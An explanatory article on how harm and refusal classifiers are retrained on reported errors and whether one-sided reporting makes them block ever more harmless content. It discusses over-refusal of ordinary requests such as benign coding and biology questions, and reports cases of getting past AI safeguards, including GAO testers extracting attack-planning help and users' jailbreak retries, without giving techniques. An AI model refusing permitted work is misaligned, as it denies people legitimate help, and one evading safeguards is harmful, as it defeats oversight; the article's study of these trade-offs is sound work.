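# Harm classifiers retrained on one-sided error reports

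## What is a harm classifier, and how is it corrected after release?

A harm classifier is a machine-learning model that scores how harmful a piece of content or a request to an AI system is, so that a company can block, remove or reroute it. Social media platforms run these models on posts, images and videos, often with separate models for hate speech, spam or graphic violence. AI companies run them on users' requests to an assistant and on its answers. A harm classifier used this way is a refusal classifier, and it works separately from the assistant's own trained tendency to decline requests.

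Companies correct harm classifiers after release by training new versions, partly on mistakes that people have reported. People may report harmful material that the classifier missed far more often than harmless material that it blocked. If they do, can retraining lead a classifier to treat more and more things as harmful even though nobody decided to widen the definition, and does the widening last? This would at least resemble what the psychologist Nick Haslam calls concept creep, the gradual spread of human ideas such as trauma and bullying to new and milder cases.

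### One post and one request

*Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), a report by the British communications regulator Ofcom, describes the typical path of a post, based on two years of discussions with six companies, including Facebook and YouTube. When a user uploads a post, automated systems compare it with databases of known banned material and block any copy. If the post passes, the platform publishes it, and a classifier usually examines it within seconds. If the classifier flags the post, it typically also gives a confidence level. Some platforms remove the post immediately when confidence is very high. Otherwise the post waits, often still visible, for a human moderator to decide whether to remove it. A user whose post is removed can normally appeal.

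In an example from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), a hate speech classifier gives each post a score between 0 and 1. The platform automatically removes posts that score above 0.99 and sends those between 0.8 and 0.99 to human review. Posts that score lower stay up, and no moderator looks at them unless somebody reports them. The threshold (t) is the score at or above which the system blocks an item. A platform can add a lower threshold for review, such as the 0.8 in this example.

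The review band cannot be very wide. *Automated Content Classification (ACC) Systems* (Winder, Marsden and Rotundo, 2023) points out that a company could send every doubtful item to people and claim near-perfect moderation, but it would never have enough moderators. Companies therefore rely heavily on automated detection. According to figures that Ofcom cites, automated flagging first detected 93.7% of the videos that YouTube removed in early 2023.

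Claude Fable 5 is a model that the AI company Anthropic released in June 2026. When someone asks it a question about, say, snake venom, a smaller AI system called a classifier checks the request. If the classifier flags the request, the system sends it to a less capable model, Opus 5, as described in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The user sees a notice of the switch, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Users can report wrong blocks through a "Send feedback" button, according to the same page.

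The switch happens during the conversation, without waiting for a moderator. Other designs allow for human review. The refusal classifier in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) returns a verdict, a policy category and a confidence for that category. An application can then block a request that the classifier labels with high confidence as seeking help with a cyberattack, and send one labeled with low confidence as seeking regulated advice to a larger classifier or a human reviewer. OpenAI (2025) also describes combining real-time classifiers with human review.

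### Two errors and one threshold

A missed harm, or false negative, is a harmful item that the classifier lets through. A false positive is a harmless item that it blocks. The base rate is the share of all items that are harmful. An item counts as harmful here if it falls under the company's written policy, whether or not it hurts anyone. Ofcom notes that platforms ban some things that may only annoy people, such as spam, and allow others that some users consider harmful.

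In an invented example, a platform receives 100,000 posts in a day, of which 1,000 are harmful (a base rate of 1%). The platform scores all the posts with one classifier and tries three thresholds.

| Threshold | Harmful and blocked | Missed harms | False positives | Harmless and allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 700 | 300 | 200 | 98,800 |
| 0.7 | 850 | 150 | 1,200 | 97,800 |
| 0.5 | 950 | 50 | 5,000 | 94,000 |

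The scores are the same in every row. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 catches another 150 harmful posts and blocks another 1,000 harmless ones. The next step down catches 100 more harmful posts and blocks another 3,800 harmless ones. In this example, the second step blocks more harmless posts for each harmful one it catches because the obvious cases already have high scores, and the remaining harmful posts score about the same as many ordinary posts that resemble them.

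Because the base rate is low, even a small error rate on harmless posts can mean that most blocks are mistakes. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier blocks only about 5% of harmless posts, but these make up 84% of everything it blocks. A single headline figure can hide this, since a classifier that blocked nothing would still classify about 99% of posts correctly. Kayyali (2025), in *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, warns that a company may call a classifier "99% accurate" and mean any of several quantities, including recall (the share of harmful items it catches) and precision (the share of its blocks that are correct). In the table, recall rises from 70% to 95% as the threshold falls, while precision drops from 78% to 16%.

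For a given model, a company has to choose between taking down more innocuous content and leaving up more prohibited content. Chowdhury, a former Facebook risk specialist, treats this choice as unavoidable in the primer *Automated Content Moderation*. In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that its filters would require "much higher confidence" before removing content, which amounts to raising the threshold. Anthropic went the other way with Fable 5. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to fire on some requests that it knows are probably benign, a zone it calls a safety margin, and that it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Moving the threshold can't reduce both errors at once, but a better model can, and much of the work on classifiers aims at that.

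### The retraining cycle

A harm classifier's performance decays after training as slang, news and evasion tricks change. The platforms and vendors that Winder and colleagues interviewed for Ofcom retrain their classifiers at intervals ranging from an hour to a year. The intervals are shortest for material that changes fastest, such as spam.

Reviewers compare reported and appealed items with the policy and label each one harmful or harmless. The labelled items join the training set. A training algorithm runs the model over the examples, compares its output with the labels and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. Engineers then test the new version. Winder and colleagues describe trial runs in which the model scores live traffic but nobody acts on its decisions, followed by release to a small share of users. Once the new version is live, it lets through some harmful items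 and blocks some harmless ones, and these are the mistakes people can report next. The procedure is therefore a loop in which errors can accumulate. TSPA gives the example of a system that wrongly flags some type of content as suspicious. The system moves such content up the review queue, the reviews produce more data affected by the same bias, and the next model can become more confident in the mistake.

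User reports make poor labels by themselves. TSPA observes that users often do not know the rules, and that some file false reports to harass people. Trained reviewers fix part of this problem by checking each report, but they cannot fix the selection of items, because they label only what reaches them. Desai, in *Human-in-the-loop ML systems for platform integrity*, a set of slides for engineers, shows in a diagram that reviewers' labels exist only for the traffic that the system sends to review, and that this traffic is a biased sample. The remedy is a random audit sample, in which reviewers label items drawn at random from all traffic, both blocked and allowed, whether or not anyone complained. Many companies do something similar. The platforms in the study by Winder and colleagues have people check samples of live decisions, though some smaller companies manage this only every few weeks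 or months.

How much the cycle leans towards missed harms depends on what sets it off. Winder and colleagues report that measures of how well a model meets the company's goals sometimes trigger retraining. Their example is the number of allowed posts that users later reported as harmful, which counts only missed harms. On Desai's slide, by contrast, false positives lead engineers to retrain the model, while missed violations lead the company to revise its policy. Any lean towards missed harms must therefore come from the reports or from the company's choice of what to measure, not from retraining itself.

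Anthropic corrected its classifiers in both directions in the summer of 2026. In June, Amazon researchers reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but, by the company's account, flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Earlier in June, discussing different safeguards on AI development work, a spokesperson had told Fortune (2026) to expect "more false positives as we refine these classifiers to respond to new threats".

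In August, Anthropic corrected its biology classifier to block less. It rewrote the classifier's rules to exempt benign uses in detail, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, switches to the weaker model on biology questions fell by about 85%. Feedback played a part, but rewriting the rules first is much more deliberate than adding a batch of reported errors to a training set.

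### Four places where the category can widen

To say that a classifier "now treats more things as harmful" can mean that any of four things has moved.

The written policy is the most visible of a platform's moderation rules. Ofcom gives the example of a service that bans all nudity, including harmless kinds, so that harmful kinds do not slip past or because advertisers prefer it. X, by contrast, permitted consensual adult nudity at the time. When a company widens its policy, people draft and approve the change, so a critic can ask for their reasons. The same is true of the more detailed guidelines that some companies write for their moderators, although outsiders may never see them.

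Reviewers' labels can drift even when the policy stays the same. TSPA notes that even the most knowledgeable labellers meet edge cases where they must make a judgement call. Reviewers who spend months on reported misses could start to label more doubtful cases "harmful" without noticing it. The Amazon episode is somewhat similar. Anthropic trained the classifier to block the reported behaviour even though it regarded that behaviour as routine defensive work that several weaker models could also do.

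The model also learns a boundary between items that score above the threshold and items that score below it. A typical model is fitted to labelled examples and does not use the policy itself, so new examples raise the scores of similar items. The June update targeted one technique, but it raised the scores of ordinary debugging requests too. Class weights, which make errors on one class count for more during training, can also shift the boundary.

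Teams often choose the threshold directly, but they may instead set a target and derive the threshold from it. TSPA mentions limits on the false positive rate and the capacity of human reviewers as possible starting points. Suppose the target is to miss no more than 5% of harmful posts. When subtler harmful posts appear and get low scores, the team has to lower the threshold to meet the target. The classifier then blocks more harmless posts, though nobody has reconsidered what counts as harmful.

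The labels, learned boundary and threshold can all change without anyone making a decision about the definition of harm. The developer may still know about the effects. Anthropic knew about the debugging requests and accepted the drawback without deciding that debugging is harmful.

### What would count as a ratchet

The suspected cause is asymmetric error feedback, which means a large difference between two report rates: a, the share of missed harms that someone reports, and b, the share of false positives that someone reports. The concern is the case where a is far higher than b. The suspected effect is a ratchet, and an effect must pass two tests to count as one.

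One expected sign of retraining on one-sided error reports is that successive versions of the classifier block more and more of the same kinds of harmless item, without reversals between versions. A rise in removals is not enough to show this, because harmful content may have become more common or the company may have changed its policy. Testing for it requires scoring the same fixed set of items with each version.

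The other test for a ratchet is that the boundary does not return when the pressure ends. A platform that lowers its threshold during a crisis and raises it again afterwards has responded to pressure, but it has not ratcheted. Checking whether a boundary returned requires following one classifier through the whole episode. Anthropic's August 2026 update did not undo its June update, although the two resemble a widening and a return. The June update concerned cybersecurity and the August one biology.

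## Which mistakes get reported, and who reports them?

The report rates are the share of missed harms that get reported, a, and the share of false positives that get reported, b. The number of complaints can be a poor guide to these rates, because each mistake counts once, however many people complain about it, and a complaint counts only if it is right about the policy. For example, a user who flags a rude but permitted post has not reported a missed harm.

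If a classifier misses M harmful items in a month and wrongly blocks F harmless ones, the company receives aM valid reports of missed harms and bF valid reports of false positives. The invented platform from the earlier example has 100,000 posts a day. If people there report 40% of missed harms and 2% of false positives, then a = 0.4 and b = 0.02.

| Threshold | Missed harms (M) | Reported (40%) | False positives (F) | Reported (2%) |
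|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 300 | 120 | 200 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 150 | 60 | 1,200 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 20 | 5,000 | 100 |

In every row, people are 20 times as likely to report a missed harm as a wrong block. But at a threshold of 0.5, the company gets five times as many complaints about wrong blocks as about missed harms, because wrong blocks are so much more common. So a company that gets mostly complaints about overblocking may still have a reporting rate for missed harms (a) far above its reporting rate for wrong blocks (b).

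Complaints alone aren't enough to calculate either rate, because M and F include mistakes that nobody reported. A random audit sample can provide estimates of both. Published figures are mostly counts of complaints, so readers have to infer the rates from who can see each kind of mistake and how those people tend to respond.

### Posts that many people see

On a social media platform, anyone who sees a harmful post that the classifier missed can flag it, but often only the author knows when a post has been wrongly removed.

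The chance that a harmful post gets reported depends heavily on how many people see it. Suppose each viewer has a one in 1,000 chance of flagging it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n viewers flags it is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 1% for ten viewers, 63% for 1,000 and more than 99% for 5,000. If authors appeal 5% of wrongful removals, a harmful post with only about 50 viewers is as likely to be reported as a wrongful removal.

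Real viewers do not decide independently whether to report a post. Members of a closed group who enjoy the banned material may never flag it, even if there are thousands of them. So *a* is probably high for posts that reach many strangers, and low for posts that circulate among sympathisers or that hardly anyone sees.

According to the Ofcom figure mentioned earlier, automated flagging first detected 93.7% of the videos YouTube removed in early 2023, which leaves about 6% for users and everyone else. The rate at which users report harmful videos could still be high or low, because users have no chance to report a video that the software catches first, and the total excludes harmful videos that neither the software nor any person noticed.

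The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms and other services that carry users' content, provides formal ways to report both kinds of mistake. Five of its articles are relevant here.

Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to let anyone submit an electronic notice about content they consider illegal. The sender has to say where the content is and why they think it is illegal, and the company has to tell the sender what it decided. The article doesn't cover posts that only break a platform's own rules, so users who want to report those depend on whatever flagging tool the platform offers.

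Under Article 17, a company must send a user a statement of reasons when it removes or demotes their post, or suspends their account, because of illegal content or a breach of its rules. The statement must describe any use of automated tools and the ways to challenge the decision. The company doesn't have to send one for high-volume deceptive commercial content, which is roughly spam.

Under Article 20, online platforms other than small firms must run a free complaint system that stays open for at least six months after each decision, and they must not settle complaints by automated means alone. Both people who posted content and people whose notices the platform rejected can use the system. The total number of Article 20 complaints can therefore include alleged missed harms as well as alleged false positives.

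Article 21 lets either side take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The body's decision does not bind the platform, but the platform must cooperate in good faith and pay the fees if the user wins.

These rules should raise b, mainly through Article 17, because people can't appeal a removal they don't know about. They probably raise a as well. Article 22 gives priority to notices from "trusted flaggers", expert organisations that regulators have approved, and the DSA gives authors no equivalent priority. Even with a good appeal system, restoring a wrongly removed post usually depends on one person, who may think an appeal isn't worth the trouble.

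Appeal statistics are easy to misread. In the second quarter of 2020, the pandemic kept many reviewers at home and YouTube relied more on automated removal. It removed roughly 11 million videos that quarter, according to its transparency report. Uploaders appealed about 320,000 of the removals, and YouTube reinstated about half of the appealed videos.

Uploaders appealed only 3% of removals, but b could still be high, because it concerns only the wrong removals and many of the removals were presumably correct. If 3% of all removals were wrong, the roughly 160,000 reinstated videos would be nearly half of the mistakes, which is a high report rate. If 10% were wrong, they would be about 15% of the mistakes. The success rate of appeals doesn't show how many removals were wrong overall, because uploaders who think they have a good case are more likely to appeal. These figures are several years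 old and come from an unusual period, so they illustrate the calculation better than they describe platforms today.

### Requests that only one person sees

Usually, only the user sees a conversation with an AI assistant. When a refusal classifier misses a request for help with a phishing email, the user gets what they wanted and has no reason to report the mistake. A user harmed by an answer might report it, as might a victim who receives the phishing email, though the victim may not know that an AI system wrote it. Among user reports, then, *a* should be close to zero.

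A wrongly refused user can see the refusal and has a motive to complain. If only user reports are counted, b could easily exceed a, which is the reverse of the usual premise. tianpan.co's *The Two-Sided Cost of AI Content Filters* states that premise: missed harms turn up in screenshots and regulators' inquiries, while wrongly blocked people close the tab and leave. The post gives no report rates for AI filters. It cites a survey in which only 29% of fraud teams tracked false positives as an explicit measure, but fraud detection is a different industry.

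There is better evidence on whether refused users leave. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers an almost identical one. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this randomness to compare what users did next in the two cases, drawing on public chat logs that cover 15 models. In seven of the thirteen samples with enough data for a reasonably precise estimate, a refusal made the user 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect.

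Some users leave quietly after a refusal, though for many models the effect is small or hard to detect. Most of those who stayed tried again. Of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal, 58% repeated or rephrased the request, and another 20% used jailbreak tactics to get past the safeguards. Complaints were eight times as common after a refusal as after an answered request. But complaints without a retry made up at most about 22% of these messages, because that share also includes changes of topic, thanks and everything else.

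A complaint typed into the chat becomes a report only if someone at the company looks for it. Retries are even harder to use as reports, because a nurse asking about a lethal dose and a would-be poisoner may both rephrase after a refusal. A company that treated every retry as a false positive would train its classifier to allow harmful requests from users who keep trying.

Kireyev's figures do not measure b. The analysis covers prompts that a moderation model had scored as at least slightly risky, so many of the refusals may have been correct. The logs date from 2023 to 2025 and come from research-oriented sites, whose users were often enthusiasts testing the models. The refusals also came from the assistants themselves, and users might react differently to a block by a separate classifier.

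Companies may themselves direct users to workarounds. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* is a help page for developers who connect their own software to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It advises developers whose requests are blocked to rephrase, switch to the older Sonnet 4, or write code that automatically retries the request on Sonnet 4. It also asks them to contact support if they think the block was wrong. A developer who automates the retry has little reason to contact support, and the developer's customers may never learn that a block occurred.

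If users cannot see a block, b falls to almost zero. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with one set of invisible safeguards, but soon apologised and made them visible. Willison (2026) reproduced the company's statement on his blog.

Users can also express displeasure by choosing a different answer instead of reporting the one they dislike. On the website Chatbot Arena, people put a question to two models and pick the better reply. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, trained a model on 3,500 hand-labelled replies to recognise refusals, then applied it to nearly 50,000 of these comparisons. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time. Refusals on technical grounds, such as having no access to live data, won 16%, and refusals on ethical grounds won 8%. When an ethical refusal was compared with an ordinary answer, the refusal won 4% of the time.

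People penalized refusals less when the prompt was highly sensitive, such as one involving something illegal, so the penalty reflects more than a dislike of safeguards. But a vote still can't show whether a particular refusal was a mistake under the company's policy.

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 participants rated a series of replies. They were less satisfied with refusals than with invented answers, even though they rated the invented answers as less accurate than the true ones. The refusals expressed an inability to answer and had nothing to do with harm, so the result bears on harm classifiers only indirectly.

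Developers use human preferences of this kind to train assistants, often through a reward model that scores answers during training. Preference data thus pushes an assistant towards answering. It doesn't automatically correct a separate refusal classifier, which is trained on items labelled harmful or harmless. An assistant could become more willing to answer while the classifier in front of it kept blocking the same requests.

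The push towards answering also weakens when models replace human raters. A second paper by Pasch, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), found that language models acting as judges rated ethical refusals significantly more favourably than human users did, but found no such gap for technical refusals. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that giving general information without actionable details reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The six reward models it tested undervalued such partial answers. A company that relied on automated judges could miss much of the feedback that users would have given about refusals.

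### Official channels and outside tests

If users rarely report the harms an assistant misses, most reports of them must come from people who look for them or are legally required to disclose them. The legal duties cover almost only severe harm.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as some systems for hiring or credit scoring, to report serious incidents to national authorities. These include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers must generally report within 15 days of learning of an incident, and sooner in the most serious cases. General-purpose assistants don't normally count as high-risk systems, but Article 55 places a similar duty on developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

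The definition covers wrongful blocks only when they breach EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A system that unlawfully shut out people of one ethnic group might qualify, but an assistant that refused to discuss snake venom with a biology student would not.

Under California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI developers, a wrongly refused request cannot count as a "critical safety incident", however many people it affects. The term covers death or injury resulting from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls. Developers must normally report these incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

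Both laws also leave out nearly all missed harms. A classifier that let through thousands of phishing requests might never cause a reportable incident. The laws therefore add few reports and hardly raise the value of *a* across all traffic. However, a single report about a death could have far more influence than thousands of complaints about refusals.

Covert tests are a more productive source. In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, published results from its tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that investigators randomly assigned two of the platforms to a bombing scenario and two to an attack on the electrical grid. All four platforms refused some requests or applied other safeguards, but the investigators got past these and obtained usable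 information from each platform in less than 12 hours of testing.

One of the companies reviewed more than 300 of the prompts with GAO. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), about a third had received benign answers, a third refusals, and a third redirections towards something less harmful. Kevin Walsh of GAO replied that the investigators had still got the information they were after. Judging a system by whether it withheld that information is reasonable for someone trying to prevent an attack, but a classifier that blocked every request would pass the same test.

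GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance or for comparing the platforms. The investigators also tested whole products, so their success does not show whether a refusal classifier or the assistant's own training failed. They created the missed harms themselves and reported what they found, so their results indicate little about how often anyone reports misses in ordinary traffic.

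The tests still push companies toward refusing more. OpenAI replayed the requests behind 325 of the responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra model and found generally more refusals and safer alternatives, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). Refusing more of these requests is a sensible response to GAO's findings, but because they came from an attack-planning test, replaying them cannot show whether the new model also refuses harmless requests more often. Senator Maggie Hassan, who asked for the tests, plans to hold an early hearing on AI risks as chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, the Associated Press reported in WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026).

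Journalists and campaigners run similar tests. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* describes how researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN tested ten chatbots by posing as users interested in committing violence. Academics also test for the opposite mistake, refusing harmless requests. OR-Bench measures how often models do this, and Nahar and colleagues note that its results differed widely between families of models. Such a benchmark is much less likely to lead to a Senate hearing than a test for harmful answers, but a company that chooses to use it can get thousands of false positives that no user reported.

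### Developers who complain in public

In April 2026, users of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 filed more than 30 complaints about blocks on apparently benign content on the GitHub page of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. SC Media reported this in *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* (2026), drawing on coverage by The Register. Such complaints had risen sharply since October 2025. Users described blocks on prompts in Russian and on material for a cybersecurity course. Some said the classifier blocked them even though Anthropic had approved their work for an exemption.

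Thirty reports are few, and b can't be calculated from them. They would mean about 3,000 wrong blocks if users reported 1% of them, and about 300,000 if users reported 0.01%. The increase since October might also reflect growth in users, or people copying a complaint they had seen elsewhere. And the reports are users' own accounts of what they asked for.

Some support comes from a company that could see more than one user's errors. A customer of Cursor, a code editor that offers models from several developers, posted *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy* (2026) on its forum. Someone who appears to be on Cursor's staff replied, attributing the error to Anthropic's moderation and describing many false positives on legitimate code. They also advised the customer to switch to another model, which again solves the problem without giving Anthropic a labelled example.

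Programmers are unusually likely to report a wrong block. Many of them use these tools for paid work, a block stops that work with a visible error, and they already use public issue trackers to report faults. Someone who asks a chatbot one question about medication and gets refused has much less reason to report it. Hardly anyone would report the opposite mistake, for example by opening a GitHub issue to say that Claude Code had helped them write malware.

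### Where the asymmetry holds

The premise is most plausible for public posts with a wide audience, because many strangers can flag a missed harm, while a wrongful removal is normally reported only if the author appeals. This conclusion rests mainly on who can see the mistakes, since the appeal figures fit quite different values of b. The gap in reporting should be smaller where platforms notify authors properly and make appeals easy, and it may vanish or reverse for posts with tiny or sympathetic audiences.

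Missed harms are probably not reported more often than wrongful blocks by ordinary users of AI assistants, who have little reason to report harmful help they asked for. Both reporting rates may be low, with the rate for wrongful blocks, b, being higher. This reversal is clearest in programming tools. It is weaker in casual chat, where refused users mostly rephrase or leave, and it disappears when users can't tell that something was blocked.

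Testers, journalists and authorities press companies to catch more harm, most strongly for a few severe dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks. A company may also act much faster on one finding from these groups than on many complaints from users. Anthropic's June 2026 update, for instance, followed a single report from Amazon researchers. If refusal classifiers are retrained mainly on missed harms, it is probably because companies and outsiders search for those misses deliberately and give them more weight, even when users complain more often about refusals.

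## What happens when a classifier is retrained mainly on the harms it missed?

Wrong labels are the obvious danger in retraining. In *Some people aren't worth listening to*, Lockhart, Assefa and colleagues (2020) simulated office software that sorts documents and learns from its users' corrections. Some of the simulated users answered at random or consistently confused certain categories. The software scored each user's trustworthiness by how often their labels agreed with its own, and it sorted documents better when it ignored users with low scores.

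A filter like this would not help a company whose users are all reliable. In the simulation, a user labeled every document, so only the labels could be wrong. But people who report missed harms label only the items they choose to report, all of which are mistakes of one kind. A classifier trained on such reports can become stricter even if every report is correct.

### Correct labels from a biased sample

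Suppose that 30% of angry posts that mention a weapon break a platform's policy on threats. Reviewers can tell which ones by reading the whole conversation, but the classifier cannot. The original training data contain 100 of these posts, 30 labelled harmful and 70 labelled harmless. If the classifier has learned these frequencies exactly, it gives every such post a score of 0.30 and, with a threshold of 0.5, lets them all through.

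Another 100 posts of this kind appear the next month, 30 of them harmful. Users report half of the harmful ones, reviewers confirm the reports, and the company adds those 15 posts to the training set. Nobody reports the 70 harmless posts, because allowing them was not a mistake. The training set now has 45 harmful posts out of 115, so the score rises to 0.39. A second month of reports raises it to 0.46 (60 of 130) and a third to 0.52 (75 of 145). From then on the classifier blocks every post of this kind, although 70% of them are still harmless. All the labels are correct, and nobody has changed the policy or the threshold.

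The example can be written as a formula, though this is a simplified illustration and does not come from a published study. Let p be the true probability that an item of some kind is harmful, so its odds of being harmful are p/(1 − p). A threshold of t corresponds to odds of o(t) = t/(1 − t). The original data have a weight of 1, and each round of reports adds a weight of w to the harmful examples of every kind that the classifier still lets through.

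After n rounds, the harmful examples of such a kind weigh p(1 + nw), while the harmless ones still weigh 1 − p. The odds that the classifier has learned are therefore 1 + nw times the true odds. It blocks an item when the learned odds reach o(t), so the true odds only have to reach

o(t) / (1 + nw).

In the angry-posts example, t is 0.5 and o(t) is 1. The value of w is 0.5 because each month brings as many posts as the original data contained and people report half of the misses.

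| Rounds of retraining | Probability of harm needed for a block | Harmless items blocked per harmful one, at the boundary | Probability needed if a random audit sample joins each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 2 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 2.5 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.42 |

The drift slows as the original reports accumulate. The required probability takes 16 rounds to fall to 0.10 and 36 rounds to fall to 0.05. In this model, kinds of post that are never harmful stay safe because they produce no misses to report.

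The model makes several assumptions that favour drift. It leaves out reports of false positives, which would add harmless examples and counteract the drift. It also assumes that the company keeps every old report in the training set and that the rate of new reports never falls.

This also assumes that the share of threats among these angry posts stays at 30%. If it had risen to 60%, the same reports would have moved the classifier in the right direction. A company that looks only at reports of missed harms cannot tell whether the share has risen, because it does not know how many harmless posts of the same kind went through.

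A random audit sample provides that missing information. Suppose each round adds a sample as large as the original data to the training set, with harmful and harmless posts in their true proportions. After n rounds, the harmful examples have a total weight of p(1 + n + nw) and the harmless ones (1 − p)(1 + n). A block then requires true odds of o(t) divided by 1 + nw/(1 + n). Because n/(1 + n) is always less than 1, the divisor in the example stays below 1.5, and the required probability stays above 0.40.

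The audit sample limits the drift but doesn't remove it, because the reported misses are still added to a sample that was already representative. A smaller audit sample limits the drift less. If it were only a tenth as large as the original data, the required probability could eventually fall to about 0.14. A company could avoid this kind of drift entirely by training only on random samples, but it would need many labels. At a base rate of 1%, reviewers would have to read 10,000 random posts to find about 100 harmful ones.

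Some companies may instead treat every unreported post as harmless because it is easier. In the first month of the example, this would add 15 posts correctly labelled harmful and 85 labelled harmless, of which 15 are unreported threats. The score would fall from 0.30 to about 0.23, and the classifier would become more permissive. The direction of drift can therefore depend on how a company handles unreported posts as well as on who sends reports.

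### A neural network retrained on its misses

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2017), in *How to Learn a Model Checker*, ran an experiment very close to this model, though not on online content. They trained neural networks to predict whether a simulated physical system would reach an unsafe state within a set time. An unsafe state classified as safe corresponds to a missed harm, and a safe state classified as unsafe corresponds to a false positive. The labels were reliable because they came from running the simulation.

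One of the systems was a mathematical model of a nerve cell. The network had been trained on 20,000 examples before the experiment began. In each round, the researchers generated 10,000 new starting states and adjusted the network using only those it had misclassified as safe. Nine rounds produced only 31 such examples in total.

The researchers then compared the old and new networks on 10,000 states that neither had encountered.

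| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Missed unsafe states | 13 | 0 |
| False positives | 9 | 71 |
| All errors | 22 | 71 |
| Accuracy | 99.78% | 99.29% |

Retraining the network added about five false positives for each miss it removed. A plot of the network's predictions shows that the region it labelled unsafe had expanded to include the earlier misses and some safe states next to them.

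Retraining worked less well on a second system, a pendulum balanced on a moving cart. That system's network already missed nothing on the original test set, and six of the ten batches generated for retraining contained no misses. Retraining on the few misses in the other batches left the miss rate at zero but raised the number of false positives.

Phan and colleagues wanted a more cautious network, since failing to predict a crash is worse than a false alarm, and they describe the increase in false positives as slight. They retrained it on the misses alone, whereas a platform would normally mix new reports with its older training data. The experiment shows that 31 correct labels can widen a boundary, but it doesn't show how fast a large text classifier's boundary would move. The researchers also didn't test whether balanced retraining would shrink the region again.

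### How the boundary spreads to harmless posts

In the frequency model, reports about one kind of post affect only that kind. A real text classifier has to generalise because hardly any post repeats another word for word, so each reported post also tends to raise the scores of posts that share its features. Some of those features, such as a threat to a named person, are part of what makes the post harmful, while others are incidental.

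Suppose a training set contains 100 posts with the word "gay", of which 10 are abusive. Users then report 60 abusive posts with that word that the classifier missed, and the company adds them to the set. The abusive share of posts with the word rises from 10% to 44% (70 of 160). If the classifier relies heavily on single words, retraining will make it give higher scores to coming-out stories and film festival notices that use the word, even though nobody reported any posts like these.

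Early classifiers for abusive comments had a similar problem. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018) studied a model trained on comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. Early versions gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". The model had learned to treat names for frequently attacked groups as signs of toxicity, mainly because those names appeared disproportionately often in toxic comments rather than because of how individual comments were labeled.

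The imbalance was in the original dataset and did not come from error reports. But reports of missed abuse could easily add to an imbalance like this, because abuse aimed at a group often names the group. When a reviewer correctly labels a hundred such posts as harmful, the model gets a hundred more examples that pair the group's name with harm.

Dixon and colleagues corrected the imbalance without waiting for complaints. They added 4,620 harmless examples to a dataset of 127,820 comments, an increase of less than 4%. The examples came from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be free of abuse. The additions reduced the bias without making the model worse overall. The researchers could do this because they already knew which words to look for. A company that does not know which feature its classifier has learned would have to find it first.

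Finding such features takes deliberate tests. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) built a large test set of real online comments in which people had marked references to identity, and used it to look for less obvious biases in models already in public use. Toxicity detectors have also flagged inoffensive greetings written in African American English while missing offensive statements that contained no swear words. So a classifier that relies on surface features can be too strict with some posts and too lenient with others.

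These examples involve older classifiers. Classifiers built on current language models use more of the context and need not misclassify a sentence like "I am a gay man". They can still confuse harmful and harmless text that share subtler features. Anthropic's June 2026 update, for example, probably flagged ordinary debugging because debugging, like the requests the update targeted, involves looking for faults in code.

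### When nobody checks what was blocked

In the cases so far, the boundary moved because the new training data lacked harmless items that the classifier had allowed. A separate problem arises when nobody labels the items it blocked. *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) named and formally defined this problem, and computer scientists have studied it since.

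Suppose someone is sorting apples that may be rotten inside, and can either taste each apple or throw it away. Only tasting shows whether an apple is good. Tasting a rotten apple and throwing away a good one are both mistakes, but the sorter only finds out about the first kind.

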